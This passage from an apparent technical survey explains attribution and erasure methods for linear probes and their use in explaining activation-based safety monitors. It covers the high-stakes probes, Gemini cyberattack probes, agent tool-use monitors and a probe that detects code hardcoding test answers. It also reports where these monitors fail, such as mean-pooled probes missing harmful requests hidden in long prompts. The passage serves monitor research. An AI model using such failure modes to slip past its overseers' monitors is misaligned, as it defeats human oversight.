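Jiang tested how often this happens on three tasks. In parity, the model determines whether the sequence so far contains an odd number of ones. In the second task, it tracks the combined result of a series of permutations of three objects, and in the third, Dyck-2, it tracks how many brackets are open. The models had four layers of 128 units and used five designs: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which carries a running state forward instead of using attention) and two older recurrent networks. Four random seeds for each combination of task and design gave 60 runs.

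In each run, Jiang trained a probe for the correct answer on one layer's states, deleted the probe's direction by zero ablation, and trained a new probe on the altered states. Probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after for the transformer on Dyck-2, and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba on Parity. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. The two exceptions were both Mamba on Parity, and only one was substantial.

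The effect of such a deletion, whether near zero or large, therefore doesn't show whether the model needs the information. On Dyck-2, the transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy after the deletion, even though the new probe read the depth perfectly. That loss does show that the model relied on the deleted direction.

Jiang's paper gives inconsistent figures for how much the deletion hurts performance on Parity. The main text reports a drop of at most 4.9% for every design, but an appendix lists 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. The refitting results don't depend on these figures.

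Jiang also found a simpler cause of misleading zeros. Before training a probe, people often rescale every unit to the same variance. To convert the probe's weights back, they divide each one by the unit's standard deviation, which gives larger weights to units that barely vary. If two units have standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, and both have a weight of 1 after rescaling, their converted weights are 100 and 1. Deleting the resulting direction removes little more than the nearly constant unit. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on Parity, the probe's direction carried no more variance on average than a random one, and deleting it reduced performance by 0.02%.

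### Erasing every direction a probe can find

To make a property unavailable to linear probes, an analyst can keep deleting directions until no probe works. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced this method, called iterative nullspace projection, to remove attributes such as gender from word vectors. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
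2. Remove from every state the component along the classifier's weight vectors. This projects the states onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which its weights give a score of zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered states and remove its directions too.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.
5. Combine the deletions into one projection matrix.

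If each probe reads one copy in the state $(y, y)$, the first round leaves $(0, y)$ and the second leaves $(0, 0)$.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) turned the method into a test of what information a model uses. They applied the matrix to BERT's hidden states and measured how well the model still predicted words. They also added two controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions, to measure the damage from losing dimensions. The second gives the erased label back to the model and retrains its output layer. If performance returns, the missing label can account for the damage.

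Erasing information about broad word classes, such as noun and verb, from BERT's final layer reduced its word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while random deletions reduced it only to 89.7%. A probe could also predict from that layer, with 85% accuracy, whether a word begins a phrase. But erasing this property left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%, compared with 94.0% before erasure on that data set. The final layer therefore encoded the property, but word prediction did not depend on its linear form.

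Jiang applied the same test to the small models and measured the loss of accuracy on a scale where 1 means a fall to chance. On Parity and the permutation task, the loss was between 0.78 and 0.98 for nine of the ten combinations of task and design, while random deletions of the same size caused a loss of at most 0.039. The Dyck-2 result was harder to interpret because the procedure deleted 100 of the 128 dimensions, and deleting 100 random ones reduced the transformer's accuracy by 0.59 on the same scale. Deleting 32 directions caused a loss of 0.83 when they came from the probes and 0.04 when they were random.

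Jiang then fine-tuned two pretrained models on Parity, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Erasure reduced their relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, compared with under 0.03 for matched random subspaces. Deleting a single probe direction had reduced accuracy by at most 3.6% in Pythia and hardly at all in Mamba. The results varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19. Erasure was also incomplete, since new probes still reached accuracies of 0.54 and 0.64, where chance is 0.5.

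A large loss on Parity was nearly inevitable because parity is the answer the models have to give, and the information had to pass through the erased layers, which were among their last. The experiment is therefore a good check on deleting a single direction, which had almost no effect even though the models certainly needed the information. It doesn't show how often language models depend on a property that is not itself the answer, such as whether a message is high-stakes.

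### What erasure leaves behind

Nullspace projection removes only the information that a linear classifier can detect. When Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word vectors, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy. The later layers of a transformer are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that a linear probe can't detect. When Elazar and colleagues erased word classes from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy, which suggests that the later layers can use what remains.

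In one of Jiang's small Mamba runs, the procedure deleted 23 directions from the last layer. A new probe for Parity then scored 0.514, close to chance, but the model solved the task as well as before. Parity must have survived in a form that the linear probe couldn't decode or failed to detect.

### What else erasure removes

Erasure can also remove information unrelated to the property. Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to remove grammatical relations such as subject and object. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back only to 73.8%, so the procedure had also destroyed other information. Repeated projection also shrinks the state, as *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out, and the next normalisation step enlarges whatever is left.

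Two newer methods remove far fewer directions. Mean projection deletes, for each class, the direction from the average state of all other classes to that class's own average. LEACE makes the smallest change, on average, that leaves a linear classifier with nothing to use. A variant in *LEACE* (2023) for cases with known labels shows how this works. If $x$ is the state and $z$ the label, it computes

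$$x' = x - \Sigma_{xz}\,\Sigma_{zz}^{+}\,(z - \mathbb{E}[z])$$

where $\Sigma_{xz}$ is the covariance between the state and the label, and $\Sigma_{zz}^{+}$ is the (pseudo)inverse of the label's own covariance. This subtracts from every unit whatever the label linearly predicts about it. In the state $(y, y)$, it replaces both copies with the average of $y$ in a single step.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared the methods on BERT, which predicted 94.1% of words correctly before any information was removed.

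| Erased property | Nullspace projection | Equally many random directions | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Detailed word class | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Broad word class | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

For the first two properties, removing random directions reduced accuracy more than nullspace projection did, so the drop under nullspace projection is not evidence that BERT uses those properties. The original study found that nullspace projection did more damage than random removal, but the replication needed more projections. Mean projection and LEACE removed only 12 to 45 directions. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy at 93.7% or higher, so the larger drops under these two methods are much better evidence that BERT uses the properties they remove.

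The size of the effect still depends on the erasure method. Erasing grammatical relations lowered performance by 14.6 percentage points with mean projection but 7.3 with LEACE, although probes for those relations were equally inaccurate after both. Analysts should therefore report which erasure method they used, as with any other replacement.

According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), LEACE needs to remove at most one direction for a two-class property, after a rescaling that makes the state's coordinates uncorrelated. Nullspace projection removed an average of 96 directions from Jiang's transformer on Parity, and a probe still reached an accuracy of 0.66. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how many copies of the property the state holds, because it partly reflects how badly each probe's direction matches the difference between the class averages. Jiang's random control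 also doesn't show how much of the loss came from removing other information that correlates with Parity.

LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover AUROC. Suppose that after erasure, a linear score is 0 for every ordinary message, 1 for 90% of high-stakes messages, and −9 for the other 10%. Both classes average 0, but the AUROC is 0.9. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that classes with equal averages can still be ranked differently, so an engineer who evaluates a monitor by AUROC should also measure AUROC after erasure.

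### Later layers that compensate

Even when a removal eliminates information from one place, a later layer may compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. They used resample ablation on one attention layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's direct contribution to the model's preferred answer changed. When they ablated a layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the loss in the answer's logit (its raw score).

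In the later layers, some attention layers increased their support for the answer, and some feed-forward blocks that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less. Only the first change is a backup in the ordinary sense. The second also occurs in the earlier example, where a later block partly opposed a layer-15 head, because deleting the head also removes the opposition.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, count both as self-repair. They ablated individual attention heads in several families of models, on ordinary text instead of selected facts, and computed

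$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Some of this comes from the rescaling by normalisation described earlier, because removing a head usually makes the final state smaller. If the normalisation factor changes from $S$ to $S'$, and no other component responds, then

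$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

With a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit changes by $0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31$. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this figure as rough. They recommend either avoiding zero ablation, which can alter the scale most, or keeping the normalisation factor fixed.

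Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. A reviewer therefore can't use an average repair rate to correct the attribution for a single message. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about searches for important components, because a few components matter so much more than the rest that partial repair seldom hides them. They measured repair in the next token's logit, so the amount of repair in a monitor's score could be quite different.

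### Comparing the remedies

Suppose the layer-15 head again adds 1.2 to the monitor's log odds, but now a backup head in layer 18 adds 0.9 only when the first head's output is missing. Removing the first head lowers the log odds by 0.3, so the score falls from 0.93 to 0.91. Without the backup, it would fall to 0.80.

| Measure | First head | Backup head |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 1.2 | 0 |
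| Effect of removing it alone | 0.3 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Removing both heads together lowers the log odds by 1.2. The direct effect identifies the head that raised this particular score. The 0.3 drop measures how much the score depends on that head when the backup can respond. The Shapley values divide the joint effect between the heads, but they assign 0.45 to the backup, which contributed nothing to the original score. McGrath and colleagues raise the same question about responsibility and suggest that philosophical work on actual causation could help.

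Removing a group of parts shows whether the score depends on them jointly. This takes only one run, but the analyst has to know which parts belong together, and a model with 234 attention heads and feed-forward blocks has 27,261 possible pairs. A large gap between a component's direct and total effects can narrow the search, because it shows that later components responded. Replacing a whole hidden state also avoids having to choose among its directions. Jiang replaced the state at one position near the end of the fine-tuned Mamba with the state from another sequence, and the logit of that sequence's answer recovered 97.5% of the difference between the two runs.

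Comparing a group only with a random one can make it look more specific to a task than it is. Li and Subramani found that removing the heads and blocks selected for a task usually hurt performance on it more than removing a random set of the same size and composition. But removing the set selected for another task hurt performance about as much. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific to their own task. The reviewer should therefore compare a group selected for "surgery" with one selected for an unrelated topic as well as with a random one.

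Subspace erasure requires labelled examples, but once the eraser is ready, it takes only a few runs of the language model. Mean projection requires little more than class averages, while nullspace projection can take hundreds of rounds of training. If the reviewer had labels for whether each message mentions surgery, they could test whether the monitor's score depends on linearly readable information about surgery at a given layer. The test wouldn't identify which head supplied that information, and it can't reveal a cause that nobody thought to label, such as the question mark.

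Shapley averaging doesn't require the analyst to guess the groups, but it takes by far the most compute. Sampling 1,000 orders of 234 components takes about 234,000 runs for a single message, many of them with most of the model ablated. It is worth considering for dividing credit among a short list of parts.

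## Explaining the score of a monitor that reads hidden states

When explaining a monitor, the output of interest is the monitor's score rather than the assistant's reply. A monitor is much smaller than the transformer it reads. A linear probe has no later layers that could compensate for a removed input or respond strangely to an unnatural state, so an analyst can divide its score exactly among its inputs.

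### Monitors in current use

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built monitors much like the one in the running example. They trained small probes on hidden states from layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers, using messages written by GPT-4o. They then tested the probes on six datasets from other sources, including medical dialogues and conversations with tool use, and found a mean AUROC above 0.91. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers discarded cases it found ambiguous, so the AUROC measures how well the probes match GPT-4o's labels on cases it found clear.

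At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary messages, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a classifier. If one conversation in a hundred is high-stakes, then among 10,000 conversations the probe would correctly flag 43 and wrongly flag 99, so about 70% of its flags would be false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a first filter. A probe reuses hidden states that the assistant has already computed, so it needs only about a millionth of the compute used by the language models it matched.

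In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. They tested an arrangement in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the rest, about 8%, to a language model. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

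A message has many hidden states, and the monitor has to turn them into one score. If $h_i$ is the state at position $i$ of $n$, the common designs are:

- Last token: $w \cdot h_n$.
- Mean: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w \cdot h_i$.
- Maximum: $\max_i\, w \cdot h_i$.
- Attention: $\sum_i \alpha_i\,(v \cdot h_i)$, where the weights $\alpha_i = e^{q \cdot h_i} / \sum_k e^{q \cdot h_k}$ depend on a second learned vector $q$.
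- Rolling means: the highest average over any run of, say, 10 or 40 consecutive tokens.

In the high-stakes experiments, attention and mean pooling did well and the last token consistently did badly.

### The exact attribution of a linear probe

Suppose the monitor reads a single state $h$ and its log odds are $\ell(h) = w \cdot h + b$. The analyst chooses a reference state $r$ and subtracts:

$$\ell(h) - \ell(r) = \sum_j w_j\,(h_j - r_j)$$

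The bias $b$ cancels, and each dimension $j$ has attribution $a_j = w_j(h_j - r_j)$. Replacing $h_j$ with $r_j$ lowers the log odds by this amount, whichever other dimensions the analyst has already replaced. Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values computed with this reference therefore give the same attributions. With mean pooling, the formula also splits the score across positions, and dimension $j$ at position $i$ has attribution $w_j(h_{ij} - r_j)/n$.

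The division is exact for log odds, but not for the score between 0 and 1. If two dimensions each contribute 1.2 to the flagged message's log odds of 2.59, replacing the first lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.80, and then replacing the second lowers it to 0.55. The second dimension appears to matter about twice as much only because the monitor's squeezing function is steeper over that range.

The contributions also don't depend on the units of measurement. If an engineer divides a dimension by its standard deviation before training, the coefficient for the original units is the learned coefficient divided by the same number, so the product of coefficient and value stays the same. A list of large weights does depend on the units, as Jiang's nearly constant unit showed.

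### Two kinds of risk in an agent monitor

Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, applied this arithmetic to a monitor for agents, which are language models that act by calling tools. The monitor runs the record of an agent's actions through a separate model, Qwen3-4B, and reads a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at layer 22. With training data from all six of their benchmarks, its linear probe reached an average macro-F1 (a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 80.7, compared with 62.3 for the best existing safety model. When they left each benchmark out of training in turn, the probe averaged 62.6 and the safety model 61.1. The attribution therefore explains a monitor that works well mainly on the kinds of data it was trained on.

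The comparison covers two risks, harmful content and unsafe tool use. Harmful content is dangerous because of the words themselves, such as instructions for arming a drone. The danger in unsafe tool use depends on how an action fits its context. In one example, an agent passes a user's password to a login tool, and the safe and unsafe versions differ only in the tool's description. The safe description names the two inputs "username" and "password", while the unsafe one calls them "u" and "p" without explaining either.

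For each pair, Jiao and Anderson used the safe record as the reference and computed every dimension's contribution to the difference in log odds. They averaged the contributions over 30 tool-use pairs and 258 content pairs, none of which the probe had seen in training. They then added the contributions from the largest down until the sum reached half of the total.

| Risk | Dimensions that carry half of the difference | Share of the other risk's difference they carry |
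|---|---|---|
| Unsafe tool use | 23 | 10.9% |
| Harmful content | 16 | 0.7% |

They conclude that the score relies on mostly different dimensions for the two risks. The small shares in the last column support this. The content set carries 0.7% of the total, close to the 0.6% that a random set of 16 dimensions would carry on average. The tool-use set carries about twelve times the share expected of a random set its size, so the separation is incomplete.

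The counts of 23 and 16 are weaker evidence that the score is concentrated in a few dimensions, because positive and negative contributions cancel in the total. If 1,300 dimensions contributed +1 each and 1,260 contributed −1 each, the total would be 40, and any 20 of the positive contributions would add up to half of it, even though every dimension contributed the same amount in absolute value. Comparing the total with the sum of the absolute contributions would show how much cancellation there was.

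### What exact arithmetic leaves open

The choice of reference also changes the total difference in log odds to be explained. Suppose the average conversation has log odds of −3, and the same user's message about dinner on Friday has log odds of −1. The flagged message is then 5.59 above the first reference and 3.59 above the second. A dimension that responds to any plan for Friday can receive a large contribution relative to the average conversation and none relative to the dinner message. Jiao and Anderson's reference for tool use is a strong choice because it is a real hidden state and the two records differ in only one tool description. The content pairs share a scenario, but the agent's words differ throughout, so the contributions may include differences in style.

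Correlated dimensions make the contributions easy to misread. Haufe and colleagues (2014), in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*, warned researchers who decode brain recordings that a large weight can fall on a channel carrying no information about the property of interest. Suppose the stakes of a message are $z$, and two dimensions are

$$h_1 = z + n, \qquad h_2 = n$$

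where $n$ is unrelated variation, perhaps due to the message's length. The probe $h_1 - h_2$ recovers $z$ perfectly. On a message with $z = 1$ and $n = 3$, measured from a reference of zero, the contributions are 4 and −3. A reviewer might take the −3 to mean that $h_2$ represents reassuring evidence. In fact $h_2$ says nothing about the stakes, and the probe uses it to subtract the noise in $h_1$, as the linear model in Hooker and colleagues' synthetic test probably did with its uninformative features.

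Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, which gives a pattern showing how each dimension varies with the decoded signal. If $z$ and $n$ are independent with variance 1, the weights $(1, -1)$ become the pattern $(1, 0)$. This pattern correctly shows that only $h_1$ varies with the stakes, but it is a poor guide to which dimensions the monitor uses, since replacing $h_2$ changes the score by 3. The weights and the pattern measure different things, much as marginal and conditional sampling do.

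Equally accurate probes can also spread their weights differently over correlated dimensions. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes to tell true statements from false ones, using different strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, but the 30 most heavily weighted features under the strongest penalty had an overlap of only 0.07 with the top 30 of the unpenalised probe, where 1 means identical. Each attribution would still be exact for its own probe, but it would not show where the language model stores truth.

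The number of dimensions also depends on the choice of axes. If an analyst rotates the hidden state so that one axis points along $w$, the probe's score depends only on that axis, which then accounts for the whole difference for both kinds of risk. The figure "23 of 2,560" is therefore specific to the model's original axes, which have no special status in the residual stream.

### Removing a word and removing a hidden state

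An analyst can run two different experiments to find which word caused a flag. The first changes the text and reruns the model. McKenzie and colleagues' probe flagged a harmless message from someone who had used the emergency exit to collect a food delivery and worried that this was wrong. When they removed the word "emergency", the probe rated the message low-stakes. Removing an input token in this way is called occlusion, and it can change the hidden states at every later position.

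In the second experiment, the model processes the intact text, and the analyst withholds one position's state from the monitor. No other hidden state changes. Suppose the monitor averages its token scores, and the last four tokens of the flagged message have the following scores, with the rest ignored:

| Input to the monitor | surgery | on | Friday | ? | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact message | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.00 |
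| State at "surgery" withheld | – | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.33 |
| "surgery" replaced by "party" in the text | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |

Replacing the word gives it an attribution of 3, while withholding its state from the monitor gives −0.33 because that state scores below the average of the four. Both attributions are correct, because the word caused the high scores but most of its effect reached the monitor through the states at later tokens. The contrast is sharper with a last-token monitor, where withholding any state but the last has no effect.

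A reviewer who wants to know what the user wrote to trigger the flag needs the first experiment. The second shows where the monitor read the information, which helps an engineer choose a layer or a pooling method. A heat map of token scores belongs with the second experiment, so a bright patch on "Friday" doesn't mean that the word "Friday" triggered the flag.

### How pooling changes the attribution

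Pooling can make a decisive state look unimportant. For example, if three tokens have scores of 3.0, 2.9 and 0.1, a monitor that uses the maximum gives 3.0. Withholding the top token lowers the score to 2.9, so its attribution is only 0.1. Withholding either of the other tokens alone doesn't change the score, so their attributions are zero. But withholding the top two together lowers the score by 2.9.

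| Token score | Maximum, withholding one token | Maximum, Shapley value | Mean, withholding one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.50 |
| 2.9 | 0 | 1.43 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.03 | −0.95 |

The maximum is like a graded form of OR, so removing one high-scoring token can leave the score almost unchanged if another remains. Shapley values (here with a score of 0 when no tokens remain) assign credit to both high-scoring tokens, although the second had no influence on this particular score.

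For attention pooling, let $s$ be the monitor's output before squeezing and $s_i$ the score $v \cdot h_i$ of one token. Withholding that token makes the remaining weights grow until they sum to one again, and its attribution is

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1 - \alpha_i}\,(s_i - s)$$

Mean pooling is the special case in which every weight is $1/n$. The alternative is to keep the weights fixed and attribute to each token its term in the sum, $\alpha_i s_i$, so that the attributions add up to $s$ exactly. McKenzie and colleagues plot the attention and the token scores separately, and one of their examples shows why both are needed. The word "jammer" had a high score, but the probe gave the most attention to "research" and "purposes" and rated the message low-stakes. Suppose "jammer" has a score of 4 and a weight of 0.1, while the other two words together have a score of −1 and a weight of 0.9. The output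 is then −0.5. With fixed weights, the attributions are 0.4 for "jammer" and −0.9 for the other two words. Withholding those two words raises the output to 4, because "jammer" then has all the weight. This gives them an attribution of −4.5, which better explains why the monitor missed the message.

Kramár and colleagues showed how much pooling matters in long prompts. They trained these probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, some of which contained a harmful request placed among code.

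| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax (sum of several maxima) | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention within rolling windows | 3.03% | 1.23% |

With mean pooling, a request of 20 tokens that each score 10 points above the rest raises the average of 900,000 tokens by only about 0.0002, and no single token could have a noticeable attribution. Taking the maximum score solves this, but any ordinary token could then trigger a false alarm. In MultiMax, each of several learned vectors selects its own highest-scoring token, so at most one token per vector can lower the score when the analyst withholds it. A short list of responsible tokens therefore partly results from the monitor's design.

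The last three probes in the table also pass each hidden state through a small nonlinear network before pooling. An analyst can still divide an attention probe's output by position, but can no longer divide it exactly by dimension. Removing a dimension then raises the same problems with replacement values as it does in the transformer.

### When sparse features miss most of the score

Individual dimensions rarely have an obvious meaning, so analysts often restate a probe's score in terms of SAE features, the sparse directions that a sparse autoencoder learns. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i$ and direction $d_i$, and $e$ is the part of the state that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, then, leaving out a constant,

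$$w \cdot h = \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot e$$

Each feature's contribution is again exact. But the last term belongs to no feature, and nothing guarantees that it is small.

Tiwari and colleagues found a case where the autoencoder's reconstruction error made up most of a probe's score. The published probe reads layer 20 of Qwen3-8B and distinguishes correct code from code that cheats by hardcoding the answers to the visible tests. Its margin, the distance from its decision boundary, was 3.84 on the real hidden states and 1.00 on the autoencoder's reconstructions. The reconstruction error accounted for the other 2.84, or 74% of the margin.

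They then looked for the features the probe relies on. One method ranked features by how closely their directions align with the probe's weights. The other used a learned, sparse selection of features whose contributions together reproduce the probe's margin. Ablating the top 50 features from the learned selection flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions on reconstructed states but only 2.1% on real ones. With the alignment ranking, about a third of predictions flipped on reconstructed states and almost none on real ones.

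The gap arises because the probe is linear, so subtracting a feature lowers the margin by the same amount in both cases. A drop of 1.2 takes a margin of 1.00 below zero and flips the prediction, but it leaves a margin of 3.84 at 2.64. Anyone who tested only the reconstructions would conclude that 50 features explain much of the monitor's behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues recommend first checking how much of the probe's signal the features preserve. Without that share, readers can't tell whether the listed features explain most of the score or a quarter of it.

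### Tracing the score to earlier layers

The exact attribution ends at the layer the monitor reads. It can show that a dimension contributed 1.2 to the score, but not how earlier layers produced that dimension's value. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces a probe's score further back using transcoders, which replace each feed-forward block with sparse features that approximate its output. The analyst can then follow contributions between features along linear paths and build a graph whose nodes are features and whose edges show how strongly one contributes to another. Earlier work built such graphs to explain the next token, but here the endpoint is the probe's score.

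They tested the graphs by removing features and measuring the monitor's score again. For comparison, they built a graph for the model's next token on each prompt.

| Features removed | Toxicity, Gemma-2-2B | Truthfulness, Gemma-2-2B | Toxicity, Llama-3.2-1B | Truthfulness, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.52 | 41.87 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.28 | 29.84 | −0.10 | 0.11 |
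| In both graphs | 36.50 | 2.93 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Only in the next-token graph | 101.82 | 41.84 | 0.43 | 0.09 |

In Gemma, features from the probe's graph clearly affect the score, while features found only in the other graph barely affect it. The evidence from Llama is less consistent. Removing the shared features raised its toxicity score, and removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe changed nothing.

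The features can reveal shortcuts that a monitor relies on. Two features in the first layer predicted the toxicity score well. One responded to insults about people's intelligence and the other to expletives and slurs, which suggests that the toxicity probe depends heavily on particular words. For sentiment, the most informative feature was almost equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it probably indicates that a text is a review. An engineer could check either finding by rewording messages and rerunning the monitor.

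Palit and colleagues acknowledge that the transcoder's errors carry over into the graphs, so a feature that the transcoder omits does not appear in the graph. The code probe shows that it would help to report how much of a probe's score the graph leaves unexplained.

### Whether numerical noise hides small differences

Computers round numbers, and the rounding can change when a server processes a different number of messages together, so a difference of 0.1 in a monitor's score between two runs might be noise. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how often such changes alter a probe's classification, using three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and probes for film-review sentiment and spam.

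In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing only the number of messages moved the hidden states by about 1% of their length, but verdicts hardly changed. When the probes read the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts differed between runs with different settings. In the more precise float32 format, changing the number of messages changed none of 201,960 verdicts.

The share of verdicts that changed between runs rose to 2.8% by the twentieth token of the model's own output, mainly because the runs had generated different text. Rounding sometimes changes which of two almost equally likely words the model picks next, and the text differs from then on. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched. An analyst comparing scores on generated text should therefore use the same stored text in both runs.

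Rounding error can change an attribution even when the monitor's verdict stays the same. A shift of 0.05 in the log odds almost never moves a score across the threshold, but it is half the size of an attribution of 0.1. It could also change which token has the highest score when the top two scores are 3.0 and 2.9. The size of the shift depends on how much of the rounding error lies along the probe's weights, and Khatri found that the error is not confined to directions that have no effect on a probe's score.

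The reviewer can measure the noise by running the unedited message several times in batches of different sizes and recording how much the log odds vary. Attributions smaller than that spread are not worth ranking. Running both the original and the edited version in float32, in batches of the same size, should remove most of the noise. The exact attribution of a linear probe is less affected by this noise because it needs no second run of the model when the reference is a stored average.

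## Whether the features a monitor reads also drive the model's behaviour

An exact attribution explains the monitor's score, but it takes separate evidence to show that the same features drive the assistant's behaviour. The assistant's later layers apply different weights to the hidden state than the monitor does. Suppose the reviewer finds that an SAE feature for surgery adds 1.2 to the log odds of the flagged message. To find out whether the assistant also relies on that feature when it writes its reply, an analyst has to remove the feature and measure the effect on both the monitor's score and the reply.

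### A probe for true statements

Tiwari and colleagues, who found that an autoencoder missed most of a code probe's score, ran their main experiment on a truth probe. They gave Gemma-2-9B factual statements about cities, inventors, chemical symbols and similar subjects, and told it to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False", to each. The probe is a single direction in the hidden state at layer 20, read at the last token of the prompt. It separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. A sparse autoencoder splits the same hidden state into 16,384 features.

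The probe ranking ordered these features by the alignment between each feature's direction and the probe's weights, $|w \cdot d_i|$. The model ranking used the absolute gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to each feature's activation, averaged over the statements. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, more than the 0.6 expected by chance. The other 88 features most closely aligned with the probe were not in the top 100 of the model ranking.

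They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed. Features near the top of both rankings (shared features) flipped 13% of answers, features near the top of the probe's ranking alone flipped 6%, and random features flipped 1%. The abstract's figure of 27% is for 54 shared features and shouldn't be compared with the results for sets of 16. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. With 28 shared features, the rates were 12.2% for the shared set and 8.5% for the probe-only set.

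A further comparison includes more ways of choosing the 16 features, with results averaged over five random seeds. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's score.

| How they chose the 16 features | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.16 |
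| Size of the model's gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

A learned selection picks the features with the largest contributions by multiplying each feature's alignment by its activation, as an exact attribution does. Removing these features changed the probe's score most and also flipped the most answers, almost as many as deleting the probe's whole direction (18.1%). Tiwari and colleagues' claim that effects on the probe run opposite to effects on behaviour holds when the shared features are compared with the most closely aligned ones, but not for the features that contribute most. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a probe's largest weights are a poor guide to what the model uses, but much weaker evidence against using the largest contributions.

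The gradient and weight rankings both ignore whether a feature is active, and removing an inactive feature does nothing, however highly it ranks. The 12% overlap is therefore between two lists that are both poor guides to which features are influential, and it doesn't estimate what share of the probe's features the model uses. The random sets are also a weak control, because most SAE features are inactive at any given token. Random features matched for activity would be a fairer one.

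Removing the shared features made Gemma answer "False" more often but didn't make it more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Gemma had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so more answers could change to "False", but the rate of change was also higher, at 12% of the "True" answers compared with 4% of the "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The shared features seem to make Gemma more likely to answer "True" whether or not the statement is true.

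Even deleting the whole direction left about 82% of the answers unchanged. Some of those answers may not depend on the truth signal at all, and others may use copies of it elsewhere in the state, like those detected by refitting the probes. The results also come from one model, one layer and one autoencoder. Tiwari and colleagues report that the autoencoder's reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the real states, but this doesn't measure how much of the truth probe's score the features preserve.

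### Attributions for a probe and effects on the model

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used standard attribution methods to test whether the features a probe reads also drive the model's behaviour. They trained probes to recognise positive film reviews from 32,768 SAE features in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, and computed each feature's attribution for the probe's score. They then changed the activation of individual features and measured the effect on GPT-2 itself, using its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

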